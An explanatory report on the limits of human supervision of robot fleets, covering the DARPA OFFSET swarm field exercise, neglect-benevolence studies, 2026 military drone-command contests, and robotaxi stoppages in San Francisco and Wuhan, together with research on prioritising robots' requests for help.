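A supervisor who checks robots one at a time cannot keep up with a hundred of them, so designers have tried to let the supervisor direct the whole group as a swarm, whose robots coordinate among themselves. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can, based on the last field exercise of OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme. The exercise is good evidence that a trained person can set a large group of robots to work and redirect it, but much weaker evidence that the same person would notice when one robot goes wrong.

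### The exercise at Fort Campbell

DARPA wanted infantry units to be able to scout several city blocks with up to 250 robots. In November 2021, two teams, one led by Raytheon BBN and the other by Northrop Grumman, brought more than 300 robots to a mock town at Fort Campbell where the army trains for urban combat (DARPA, *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment*, 2021). Scouting the town without the robots would probably take more than a company of soldiers, according to the U.S. Army's *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*. Adams and her co-authors belonged to the Raytheon team and studied only its commanders.

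The team used small wheeled rovers and several models of drone, costing from about $750 to $3,900 each. It also used simulated robots, which appeared on the commander's display and took the same orders. Printed markers around the town stood for civilians, hostile fighters, explosives and a high-value target. The robots had to gather information, locate the target and then secure it. Some markers could disable a robot over Bluetooth. A disabled rover drove to a "medic" if the swarm had found one, while a disabled drone flew back to the launch area.

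Two commanders took turns, and in most shifts one of them directed the whole swarm. The commander worked upstairs in a concrete-block building, wearing a virtual-reality headset, and could hear the drones take off but not see them. The headset showed a three-dimensional model of the town, which the commander could turn, enlarge and move with hand controllers. Pointing at a robot brought up a symbol with its type, battery level, connection and current task. A count of the available robots stayed in view, and a synthetic voice announced failed tasks.

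### Commanding by plays

In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, an interview, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback in American football, who calls a prepared play and adjusts it to the situation. The paper calls these plays tactics. A typical one works as follows:

1. The commander chooses a play, such as surveying a building, and points to the building.
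2. The commander names the robots to use or leaves the choice to software called the dispatcher. The dispatcher looks for nearby robots with the right equipment, for instance drones with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof.
3. Each robot plans its own route and tries to get round anything that blocks it.
4. The robots report what they find. A drone with a low battery can call a replacement before it flies back.
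5. The play stays on the display until the robots finish or the commander stops it.

Before a mission, the team also combined plays into a plan with several phases, and the commander could start part of it with a single signal. On 16 November, an eight-play plan sent out the first robots within seconds.

Starting a plan added little to the commander's workload. Preparing a new play raised the workload until the commander sent the order. Choosing robots individually was harder, and one commander called it tedious and error-prone. When commanders could not rely on automatic selection, they had no attention left for the wider mission.

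In early shifts that mixed real and virtual robots, the dispatcher also failed to keep the two separate. One commander had to select virtual drones by hand, knowing that a mistake could launch a real drone near the safety crew.

### How often the commander was overloaded

Adams and colleagues measured workload in two ways. About every ten minutes, an experimenter asked the commander to rate five kinds of workload, plus stress and fatigue, from 1 to 7. Meanwhile, a chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured noise. An algorithm combined these readings into a workload estimate every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload.

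Over 12 shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates (about 3%) reached that threshold, or roughly half an hour in 17 hours. Eight of the shifts had some overload, and the longest unbroken spell lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds. The commanders' own ratings, converted to a 100-point scale, averaged 33, compared with 47 for the algorithm.

Overload did not simply rise with the number of robots, as five of the shifts illustrate.

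| Shift | Commanders | Real robots | Virtual robots | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00 | 1 | 0 | 26 | 9.5% |
| 14 November | 1 | Up to 93 | Up to 118 | 0.5% |
| 16 November | 1 | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
| 18 November, 10:00 | 1 | 27 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 18 November, 13:30 | 2 | 140 | 50 | 0% (one commander measured) |

The share of estimates that reached the overload threshold was highest on a rainy day when the team stayed in a hotel conference room and used only 26 virtual robots. The commander's tasks seem to have mattered more than the size of the swarm. On 16 November, visitors watched the first 35 minutes, and the team wanted to keep as many robots moving as possible. The commander reached the overload threshold in 16% of the estimates while the visitors watched and in less than 5% after they left. The longest spell of overload came the next day, when the mobile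 network kept failing and the commander struggled to get the system to accept orders.

The estimates have a serious gap because Adams and colleagues did not measure visual workload, which they expected to be a main part of the job. The headset could not be combined with their eye tracker, so they used an average from a model of one person supervising one large drone. That average stays the same when the commander struggles to follow a crowded display, so the estimates could miss the kind of overload that a hundred robots are most likely to cause.

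Other parts of the measurement were weak too. Even in the five shifts when the noise meter produced good readings, it worked less than a quarter of the time, and the researchers replaced the bad readings with random values based on the good ones. Adams acknowledges in Oregon State University's *Drones and swarm robotics* that the algorithm had been trained on a different kind of task. Some errors probably made the workload look too high, since stress raises heart and breathing rates even when the work is not physically hard.

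The commanders' ratings cannot make up for these problems because they were too infrequent to catch most short peaks. On 17 November, only one scheduled rating coincided with a high estimate, and the team missed that rating because it was distracted.

### What the headline leaves out

Oregon State University says in *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* that the project deployed up to 250 vehicles at once. The paper gives lower figures for the final exercise, where the largest swarm had 190 robots, 50 of them virtual. Two commanders shared that swarm and sent out 110 of the robots.

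The claim that one person supervised a hundred robots depends partly on simulation. In the shifts that produced workload data, a single commander had at most 93 real robots, except for one shift when the team prepared 118 but network failures kept almost all of them on the ground. On 16 November, the commander sent out 74 different real robots while the visitors watched. The total reached 103 only after the team added virtual robots, which never block one another or need a new battery.

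The commander did not steer the robots or watch each one. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises, but the pictures were poor and the robots often lost their connection. Other people did much of the remaining work:

- Colleagues laid out the robots and changed the drones' batteries, which lasted 10 to 20 minutes.
- Safety spotters watched from the field.
- Someone walked through the launch area to revive disabled drones.
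- A team member ran the dispatcher from a separate place.
- Another told the commander which plans and plays to start.

A ratio of a hundred robots to one commander does not count any of these people. The two commanders were also unusually experienced. Both had joined the project in 2017, helped to build the system and used its interface for three to eight hours a week, so their results are weak evidence of how a soldier would do after a short course.

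Adams and colleagues set out to measure workload, not commanders' ability to detect problems. They report that the commanders completed their missions, but they give no overall score, such as the share of markers found. They also did not count missed events, wrong actions by individual robots or how long commanders took to notice them. Laboratory studies such as those by Hunt and colleagues do test whether people spot a missing drone, but with far smaller swarms.

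Two incidents suggest why those missing measurements matter. On 17 November, in gusts of up to 28 mph, some of the older drones began falling almost as soon as the plan started at 13:31. The commander's display was not receiving the robots' positions. Colleagues asked for a recall, but the commander could not begin one until 13:37. On another occasion, position reports arrived at least half a minute late, and the commanders went on assigning tasks although they knew the display was wrong.

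The robots' recognition task was also easier than in a real mission, because they only had to read printed markers. A swarm that had to recognise people and weapons would make more mistakes. Adams and colleagues expect that false reports, or displays showing how confident the software is, could add to the commander's workload.

### Making the work independent of the group's size

Plays allow one person to direct more robots because the number of orders no longer depends on the number of robots. Suppose each order takes 30 seconds. Instructing 20 robots individually takes ten minutes, and instructing 100 takes 50 minutes. If one order covers a group, ordering surveys of ten buildings takes five minutes, whether each building gets two robots or ten. Computer scientists use O(n) for work that grows in proportion to the number of robots, n, and O(1) for work that stays the same.

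The supervisor's attention limits fan-out because individual robots still run into trouble, so not all the work is O(1). Suppose each robot needs two minutes of personal attention once every ten hours. Then 20 robots take up four minutes of the supervisor's time per hour, 100 take up 20 minutes, and 300 take up the whole hour. Commanding by plays raises the limit a great deal, but how far depends on how often the supervisor has to deal with a single robot.

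Crowding can also impose a limit unrelated to attention. The Raytheon team designed its system for up to 250 robots. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) examines how to deploy larger swarms from a confined launch area. At Fort Campbell, departing robots often blocked one another. They usually tried to free themselves, but the commander sometimes had to order a stuck robot to move a short way before it planned a new route.

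The display has to hide detail to keep the supervisor's work from growing with the number of robots. The Fort Campbell interface grouped robots by the play they were carrying out and showed only the most relevant markers unless the commander asked for more. Hiding detail does little harm when the group can make up for a weak member. According to *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams*, collective behaviour tends to withstand differences between robots even when individual robots are unreliable. If one of ten drones surveying a building drops out, the other nine can probably finish the job.

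A faulty robot that stays in the group is more dangerous. A drone might drift over a busy road, or have a dirty camera and report an occupied room as empty, while the display shows the survey progressing normally. The larger the group, the more likely it is to contain such a robot. If each has a 1% chance of developing a hidden fault during a mission, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is:

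chance of a hidden fault = 1 − 0.99^n

This is about 10% for ten robots and 63% for a hundred. An alarm helps only if the software recognises the fault. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on swarms in crisis management, similarly says that meaningful control depends on what operators can see and whether they can override the system.

### When a correction disrupts the swarm

A supervisor who does spot a problem can make it worse by stepping in too soon. In the fan-out formulas, a robot's performance falls while the supervisor is busy elsewhere. But a swarm that has just received an order may improve if left alone, because its robots need time to coordinate. Researchers call this effect "neglect benevolence."

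Walker, Nunnally and colleagues tested the idea with 21 people in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*. Each person guided 40 simulated robots around a field 100 metres square to look for 40 targets. The person could order the swarm to move in a direction, but each robot misjudged that direction by a random amount. Every two seconds, each robot then switched to the average direction of itself and its neighbours.

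Suppose a swarm is ordered to go north, and three neighbouring robots set off 40° left of north, 10° right and 60° right. After one round of averaging, all three are heading 10° right of north. A large swarm needs more rounds because each robot senses only those within four metres. If a new order arrives before the robots agree, it introduces new errors and the averaging has to start again. Meanwhile, the robots may drift out of range and split into separate groups. A split could make targets harder to find in this task, because a target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at once.

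Each person completed the task without a delay, with a delay of ten seconds in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted the robots' positions. The table shows the averages. A higher connectivity score means the swarm is less likely to split.

| Condition | Commands | Connectivity | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
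| Delay and predictive display | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

The delay led people to wait for the result of one command before giving another, and the swarm stayed better connected. But people found significantly fewer targets with the delay alone, and about as many with the predictive display as with no delay. The experiment is therefore better evidence that frequent commands break up a swarm than that waiting improves the final result. To separate the effect of waiting from that of the delay, researchers would have to vary how long people wait without also delaying what they see.

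People could also order the robots to keep a suitable distance from their neighbours. When people gave this command often, the swarm stayed together but ended up further off the intended direction. People found similar numbers of targets whether they used the command a lot or a little, so there was no single best way to manage the swarm.

*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proved mathematically that delaying a command can improve a swarm's performance in one class of systems, and showed how to calculate the best time to give it. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) found that people can learn to come close to that timing. Displays that show how well the robots agree can help them. But waiting is not always right. Research summarised in *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective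 Interactions* (2020) found that swarms searching simple surroundings did best with no human influence. Among obstacles and narrow passages, they needed some direction, but too much control made them perform worse.

The robots at Fort Campbell took orders from a central dispatcher and did not have to agree on a direction, so the averaging problem did not arise. Their commanders still faced a similar choice between waiting and intervening. They normally let robots in the crowded launch area sort themselves out, but on the day of the visit the commander sent new orders early to get them moving, and some of those orders added to the blockages.

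If a swarm is heading towards people, waiting for it to settle does not help. A stop command avoids the delay because ground robots can switch off their motors without first coordinating with each other. Drones, however, need a safe place to hover or land.

### Military demonstrations in 2026

The US military is looking for simpler ways to command mixed groups of robots. In January 2026, it offered $100 million in prizes for software that turns a commander's voice, text or touch input into instructions for machines, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) describes the prize as a sign that the Pentagon is looking beyond buying robots in bulk to the harder problem of commanding them.

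OpenAI joined two of the defence firms selected for the contest. Its technology would translate spoken commands into digital instructions but would not operate the swarm or select targets, according to people quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Anthropic also submitted a proposal, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). Google's submission was successful, but the company withdrew after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

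A language model could let the commander set up a play without working through menus. But it could also misinterpret the order and send a whole group of robots to the wrong building, so the commander needs a chance to check its interpretation before the robots act.

The US Department of War announced on 19 November 2026 that it had advanced the programme, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The department will publish the results only when the contest ends, so its claim that the software reduces the operator's workload is hard to assess until then.

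China has made bolder claims about how many drones one person can control. In January 2026, state television showed a test by the military's National University of Defence Technology in which a single soldier reportedly controlled more than 200 drones. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) and NDTV both relied on that broadcast, so their reports do not independently confirm the claim. The state-owned company CETC says that one person can control its swarm of 96 drones. In a video cited by the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026), its engineers also say that the drones can "operate entirely on their own without human controls". If so, the size of the swarm shows how many drones the software can coordinate, but gives little indication of how closely the person supervises them.

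### Use in combat

Reports from Ukraine describe smaller groups of drones under more direct human control. The country is short of soldiers, and *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that a unit called Lasar's Group puts one operator in charge of a raid by five bomber drones. *NATO Drones* (Fink and Westlake, 2026) says Ukraine already uses swarm systems and urges NATO to do the same.

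A hundred drones in the air together are a swarm only if they coordinate. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) reports that people routinely use the word for large Russian attacks with Shahed drones. Having a hundred drones in the air at once does not show that one person can supervise them all.

Ukrainian troops also use group control to deliver cargo at the front. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) explains that the operator marks an area on a map, and the software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes of the mission. The ministry, which is promoting the technology, says the system helped one battalion double its cargo deliveries within a month.

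The operator's attention is still a bottleneck at the end of each flight. If the manual part takes three minutes, an operator can complete at most 20 deliveries an hour, however many drones are in the air. When drones arrive less than three minutes apart, the later ones have to wait, using up their batteries near the front.

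## What happens when a whole robotaxi fleet needs help at once?

A small remote staff can usually support thousands of robotaxis because few cars need help at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused so many Waymo cars to request help at once that some stood at intersections waiting for answers. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. Cars were left standing in both cities, but only the San Francisco event clearly involved overloaded remote staff.

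### Waymo's workload on an ordinary day

In February 2026, Waymo reported about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. This ratio overstates each agent's load because many of the cars are parked or charging at any moment.

The fleet's mileage gives a better estimate. Waymo reported more than four million miles a week, which is about 23,800 miles every hour across the fleet. If a moving car averages 15 mph in city traffic, about 1,600 cars are moving at any time, or 23 per agent.

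The speed of 15 mph is an assumption. At 10 mph there would be 34 moving cars per agent, and at 20 mph there would be 17. These figures are averages over day and night, so each agent may have more cars in the busiest hours. Stationary cars can also add a little work, such as checking whether a car is clean.

Even the corrected ratio does not show how busy the agents are. Suppose each request takes an agent 30 seconds. If every moving car sends one request an hour, about 13 of the 70 agents are busy on average. If every moving car sends six, the work needs 80 agents, more than Waymo has on duty.

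No company has disclosed the actual rate of help requests. Waymo told Senator Markey only that its cars send materially fewer requests per mile than they used to. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022, but only about 6% by March 2026. Its software has evidently become better at getting round obstacles, but the percentages don't show the total number of requests.

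Waymo's rivals have published even less about their staffing. May Mobility called its remote team "relatively small", and Tesla named two centres without giving their staff numbers. Waymo's latest staffing count appears to be the one from February. By October 2026 its fleet had grown to roughly 4,000 cars, and the company wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf (2026) in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. At the February ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty. Waymo expects requests per mile to keep falling, so it may plan for fewer.

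### The San Francisco blackout

The blackout cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross, but sometimes it asks a remote agent for confirmation before crossing. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that the car then waits until an agent responds. Waymo's cars resolve most queries before an agent answers, but in these cases a slow answer kept the car where it was.

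Each delay made others more likely. A car waiting at an intersection held up the traffic behind it, which could include other Waymo cars. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that pictures from that day show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. A car could therefore receive its answer and still be unable to move.

The timeline below combines Waymo's filing with the city's records, published in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

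| Time on 20 December | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Waymo detects the first dark signals. |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation that caused the outage. A Waymo car is blocking traffic, and they have to move it. |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts sending cars back to their depots because its own buildings have lost power. City dispatchers begin calling its hotline for emergency services. |
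| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down. |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car on the way. It arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 17:43 | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later. |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service. |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports about robotaxis than at any other time that day. |

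The car at the substation was in the way more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests, so the backlog probably does not explain that incident. The reports peaked after Waymo had suspended its service, probably because cars that were already stuck stayed where they were and those returning to a depot still had to get through dark intersections.

### How many cars stopped

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo robotaxis drove in the affected area, and Waymo reported 1,593 stops, an average of almost two per car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, was therefore wrong to state in its summary of a March 2026 hearing that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled.

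California counts a stop if the car stands still for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo argues that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that it isn't always clear whether the help was necessary. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. According to SFCTA, someone had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases.

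Waymo's blog post about the outage, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings. But one stopped car can block a lane, so the cars could cause serious congestion while handling most intersections correctly.

The public still does not know how long the stops lasted or where they happened. At a regulatory conference in January, Waymo refused to give even the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo released the total number of stops. That total is a poor measure of the disruption because it counts a two-minute stop the same as a one-hour stop.

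### Emergency services on hold

The blackout also overloaded Waymo's hotline for emergency services. Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, the city's dispatchers called it 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The same dispatchers were answering the city's 911 calls, which were about 40% above average that day. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

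At the March hearing, Waymo said the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed answers on the hotline. The overload therefore made cars wait longer for help and kept people from getting through to report the most dangerous stops. Dispatchers had a similar problem on a smaller scale in June 2025, when they called the hotline five times without an effective response. SFMTA says Waymo dealt with it only after the mayor sent a text message.

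The city recorded 42 incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. The city believes the true numbers were much higher, because its staff were too busy to record everything.

### Why the agents fell behind

Waymo had too few agents for the peak, but it may have had plenty for the day as a whole. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a confirmation, and each had taken an agent 30 seconds, the work would have totaled about 58 hours. Five or six people could have handled it if the requests had arrived evenly between noon and 11 pm. If they had all arrived within an hour, Waymo would have needed about 58 people working without a pause. Two months later, it had about 70 agents on duty for all its cities.

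The real work was probably harder than in this example. Waymo gives complex jobs, such as dealing with the police and arranging towing, to a specially trained team in the United States, so not every agent could do everything the blackout required. A car that had received one confirmation might also need another at the next dark signal.

Poor connections may have contributed to the delays. The power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Two days after the blackout, a Waymo spokesperson partly blamed the outage's effect on "local connectivity" in an email quoted in *wtf happened to waymo during the blackout*. Waymo did not repeat this in its blog post or when the commission asked about causes. A complete loss of connection would not fit the evidence, since a backlog builds up only if requests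 get through, but a weak signal could have made some requests slower to resolve.

The software's caution created much of the demand. Waymo introduced the confirmation step when its service was new and says it worked well in smaller outages, but in a large outage with a large fleet, many cars sent similar requests at once. Smith also doubts whether a car that pauses in a live traffic lane should count as Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation. A Level 4 car must reach a safe state without human help. He says a car that stops where a human driver would not and waits for a person arguably belongs in Level 3, whose vehicles may rely on a human to take over.

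Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the trouble was an "operational management failure", not a software fault. In his view, Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having problems. Waymo says its cars had no notable difficulty with dark signals until about 5 pm, and it suspended rides 55 minutes later. But dispatchers had been calling the hotline since about 3 pm, when Waymo was already sending some cars back to depots. Suspending rides then would have left fewer cars on the streets when the requests surged.

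The order in which agents answer requests may also have mattered. Smith has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and suspects that they can make delays spiral. Suppose five robotaxis are waiting in a line, and one agent needs 30 seconds to help each car. If the agent starts at the front, the first car can leave after 30 seconds. But a system that treats every car separately could have the agent start at the back, and then no car would move for two and a half minutes.

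The confirmation rule and the late suspension are the best-supported explanations, because Waymo has since changed the rule and the city's records show early warnings. More agents would have shortened the backlog, but most of them would have had nothing to do on a normal day. Changing the rule is cheaper, but it removes a human check, which matters if the software is wrong about an intersection.

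### What Waymo changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had set up an alert that warns its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can act sooner. Staff can also mark part of a city as blacked out. This gives the cars the reason the signals are dark, so they send fewer requests. At the March hearing, the company said it had also given hotline staff more training and created a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first.

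The first two changes should help in another blackout. They would help less in an earthquake, when cars might encounter rubble, closed bridges and crowds in the road, and each could need a different response. Dealing with urgent cases first is useful in any emergency, as long as dispatchers can get through to report them.

It is hard to judge whether Waymo now has enough remote staff, because its representatives declined at the hearing to say how many it has for each car in operation, or when it would have more capacity to respond. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, co-author of the fan-out formula that includes waiting time, sees the blackout as a reason to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

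Someone still has to move a car that is already stuck, even with the alert and the blackout marking. Waymo and city officials agreed at the hearing that police officers and firefighters should not have to move stuck cars so often. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, complained that these responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for robotaxis.

### The Wuhan stoppage

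Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026 that cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, were blocking roads (Caixin Global, *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*, 2026). The police blamed a suspected system failure and said nobody was hurt. Over a hundred cars had stopped, some on elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, 2026).

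*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. His car stopped on an elevated ring road, and customer service did not answer his calls. About half an hour later, an automated voice cited a "network issue". He could open the doors but stayed inside because of passing traffic. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded.

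Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central system than had a fault in their driving software. If so, extra remote agents could not have helped while the link was down. The stoppage is therefore weak evidence about how many cars one supervisor can handle.

The incident is better evidence about recovery, meaning how quickly a company can move its cars and reach its passengers after remote help has failed. The unanswered calls suggest that Baidu was not ready for so many stranded passengers. Zhu argued that the cars should ideally have pulled over by themselves, which would have made recovery less urgent.

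Recovering cars in person takes far longer than advising them remotely. If 100 cars each needed a crew for 15 minutes, including the drive from the previous car, ten crews would take two and a half hours. If the link were working and each car needed only a 30-second answer, 70 remote agents could help them all in a minute. A company that plans only for remote requests may therefore be badly short of people when its cars need towing or a driver.

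### Later stoppages in 2026

Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Golden Gate Bridge after San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of charge and blocked the road, as Popa (2026) also reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*. Waymo said congestion had disrupted its normal operations. Its staff and the fire department needed several hours to reach and remove the cars, according to Trock (2026) in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*.

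In-person help was a bottleneck that night. A remote agent cannot recharge a battery or find a route through completely full streets, and these accounts do not mention a backlog of requests. Waymo knew the date of the fireworks in advance, unlike the time of the blackout, so someone responsible for the whole fleet might have prevented part of the problem by keeping cars with low batteries away from the area before the crowds left.

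In November 2026, several Waymo cars stalled when heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco with up to three feet of water in places, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). A shortage of remote agents is an unlikely cause, because only several cars were involved. An agent might have helped a car turn round before it reached deep water, but a car already stranded there would need towing.

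The same month, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways after incidents in construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The company then suspended freeway driving nationwide. Neither restriction resulted from a backlog of requests for help.

Waymo also recalled its cars to update how they handle closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic, according to Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. The intersection update matters in a blackout because police may have to direct traffic, as they did at some San Francisco intersections in December 2025. Marking an area as blacked out does not help a car interpret an officer's hand signals. If the update does not work well enough, many cars could still need a person's help at the same time.

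## Can better software and interfaces raise the limit?

After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo added an alert for surges in requests and a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. Researchers have tested more ambitious ways to order requests, along with quicker controls, better displays and ways for several supervisors to share a group of robots. Most of these helped in tests, but the tests were usually short and took place in simulators.

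### Choosing which robot to help first

The simplest rule for a queue is first come, first served, which needs no information about the requests. Shortest job first puts quick requests ahead of slow ones. Most urgent first ranks requests by how much harm each minute of delay would do.

Suppose three robots are waiting for help. The first in the queue needs six minutes, the second needs one, and the third needs three and is blocking a tram.

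| Rule | Order of service, by minutes of help | Mean wait | Wait for the robot blocking the tram |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 6, 1, 3 | 4.3 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Shortest job first | 1, 3, 6 | 1.7 minutes | 1 minute |
| Most urgent first | 3, 1, 6 | 2.3 minutes | None |

The supervisor works for ten minutes whichever rule applies. A better order protects the robots least able to wait, but it doesn't reduce utilisation. If requests take more time than the supervisor has, the backlog still grows. Slow requests may then never be handled under shortest job first, and minor requests may never be handled under most urgent first.

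Handling the most urgent request first is optimal when all requests take equally long and the robots can do nothing useful while they wait, according to *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a paper on software agents that share one person's attention. The problem is harder with real robots because their needs change while they wait. One may free itself while another drifts closer to a wall. Mathematicians call this a restless bandit problem. An approximate solution is to give each robot a score called a Whittle index, the highest price for the supervisor's time at which helping that robot now would still be worthwhile. The supervisor then helps the robot with the highest score.

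### Learning from each intervention

Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, combined the ordering of requests with learning. All the robots in their fleet run the same control software, which learns from what people do when they take over a robot. At each time step, the system assigns people as follows:

1. It gives every robot a priority score.
2. Anyone who has just started helping a robot stays with it for a minimum time, so that people do not keep jumping between robots.
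3. After that, the person stays only if the robot still has high priority.
4. Anyone who is free goes to the highest-scoring robot that has no helper.
5. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is free.

The researchers' own scoring rule ranks stopped robots first, then those whose software is most uncertain what to do, and then those most likely to fail soon. For an initial period, the rule leaves out stopped robots because their untrained software would soon fail again. People spend that time demonstrating the task instead.

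In simulations with 100 robots and ten supervisors, this rule completed more tasks than the alternatives in all three test environments. When Hoque and colleagues measured the fleet's successes against the human time required, the rule did up to 8.8 times as well as the alternatives. Unlike a new queue order, learning can reduce future requests. But in one test, with robot hands turning a cube, the rule led to more resets than the alternatives. The researchers suspect that resetting the hands promptly gave them more chances to drop the cube again.

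The simulated supervisors were computer programs assumed to understand every robot's situation perfectly, switch between robots instantly and have no network delay. Real supervisors lose time at each switch. If someone needs 20 seconds to understand a robot's situation and 30 seconds to help it, switching takes up 40% of their working time.

Hoque and colleagues also tried the system with two people and four real robot arms that pushed cubes to a target. Their rule still did best, but only by a small margin. One reason may be that people choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes. The software can then be uncertain which push to make even though any of them would work, and requesting help in those cases wastes the supervisor's time.

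### Flagging cars that have not requested help

Ordering requests doesn't help when a car misreads a street and sends no request. FleetAgent, the system by Peng and colleagues that works from short messages instead of video, is meant to find such cars. A language model on a central server uses each car's message to describe the scene, assess the car's planned path and rate how urgently a person should intervene. A rating of 0 means the plan is safe and efficient, 5 means safe but inefficient, and 10 means immediate danger. Supervisors could start with the highest ratings and use the descriptions to catch up quickly when they switch cars.

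In a test on 1,982 driving plans, FleetAgent's rating was wrong 12.1% of the time, compared with 13.6% to 16.1% for general-purpose models. A rating counted as wrong if it was lower than the correct rating or more than two points higher. A dangerous plan rated slightly too low, at 9, therefore counts the same as one rated 0, so the error rate doesn't measure how often the system would miss a serious problem.

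The researchers also created the bad plans artificially, by replacing a human driver's path with a different kind of manoeuvre, such as speeding up behind another car. A robotaxi's real mistakes may be harder to recognise. FleetAgent took 4.4 seconds on average to respond. A car at 30 mph travels about 59 metres in that time, so FleetAgent suits problems that develop slowly. No remote supervisors took part in the test.

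False alarms could also use up the time the system is supposed to save. Suppose FleetAgent rated the plans of 100 cars once a minute, or 6,000 plans an hour. If it wrongly rated 1% of them as urgent, the supervisor would get an average of one false alarm every minute.

### When people did better choosing for themselves

Even if software ranks the robots correctly, people may not work well when it tells them which one to help. Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested this in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, using a simulated search for victims in an office building. The robots followed planned routes, and when one failed, the supervisor had to drive it to the next point on its route.

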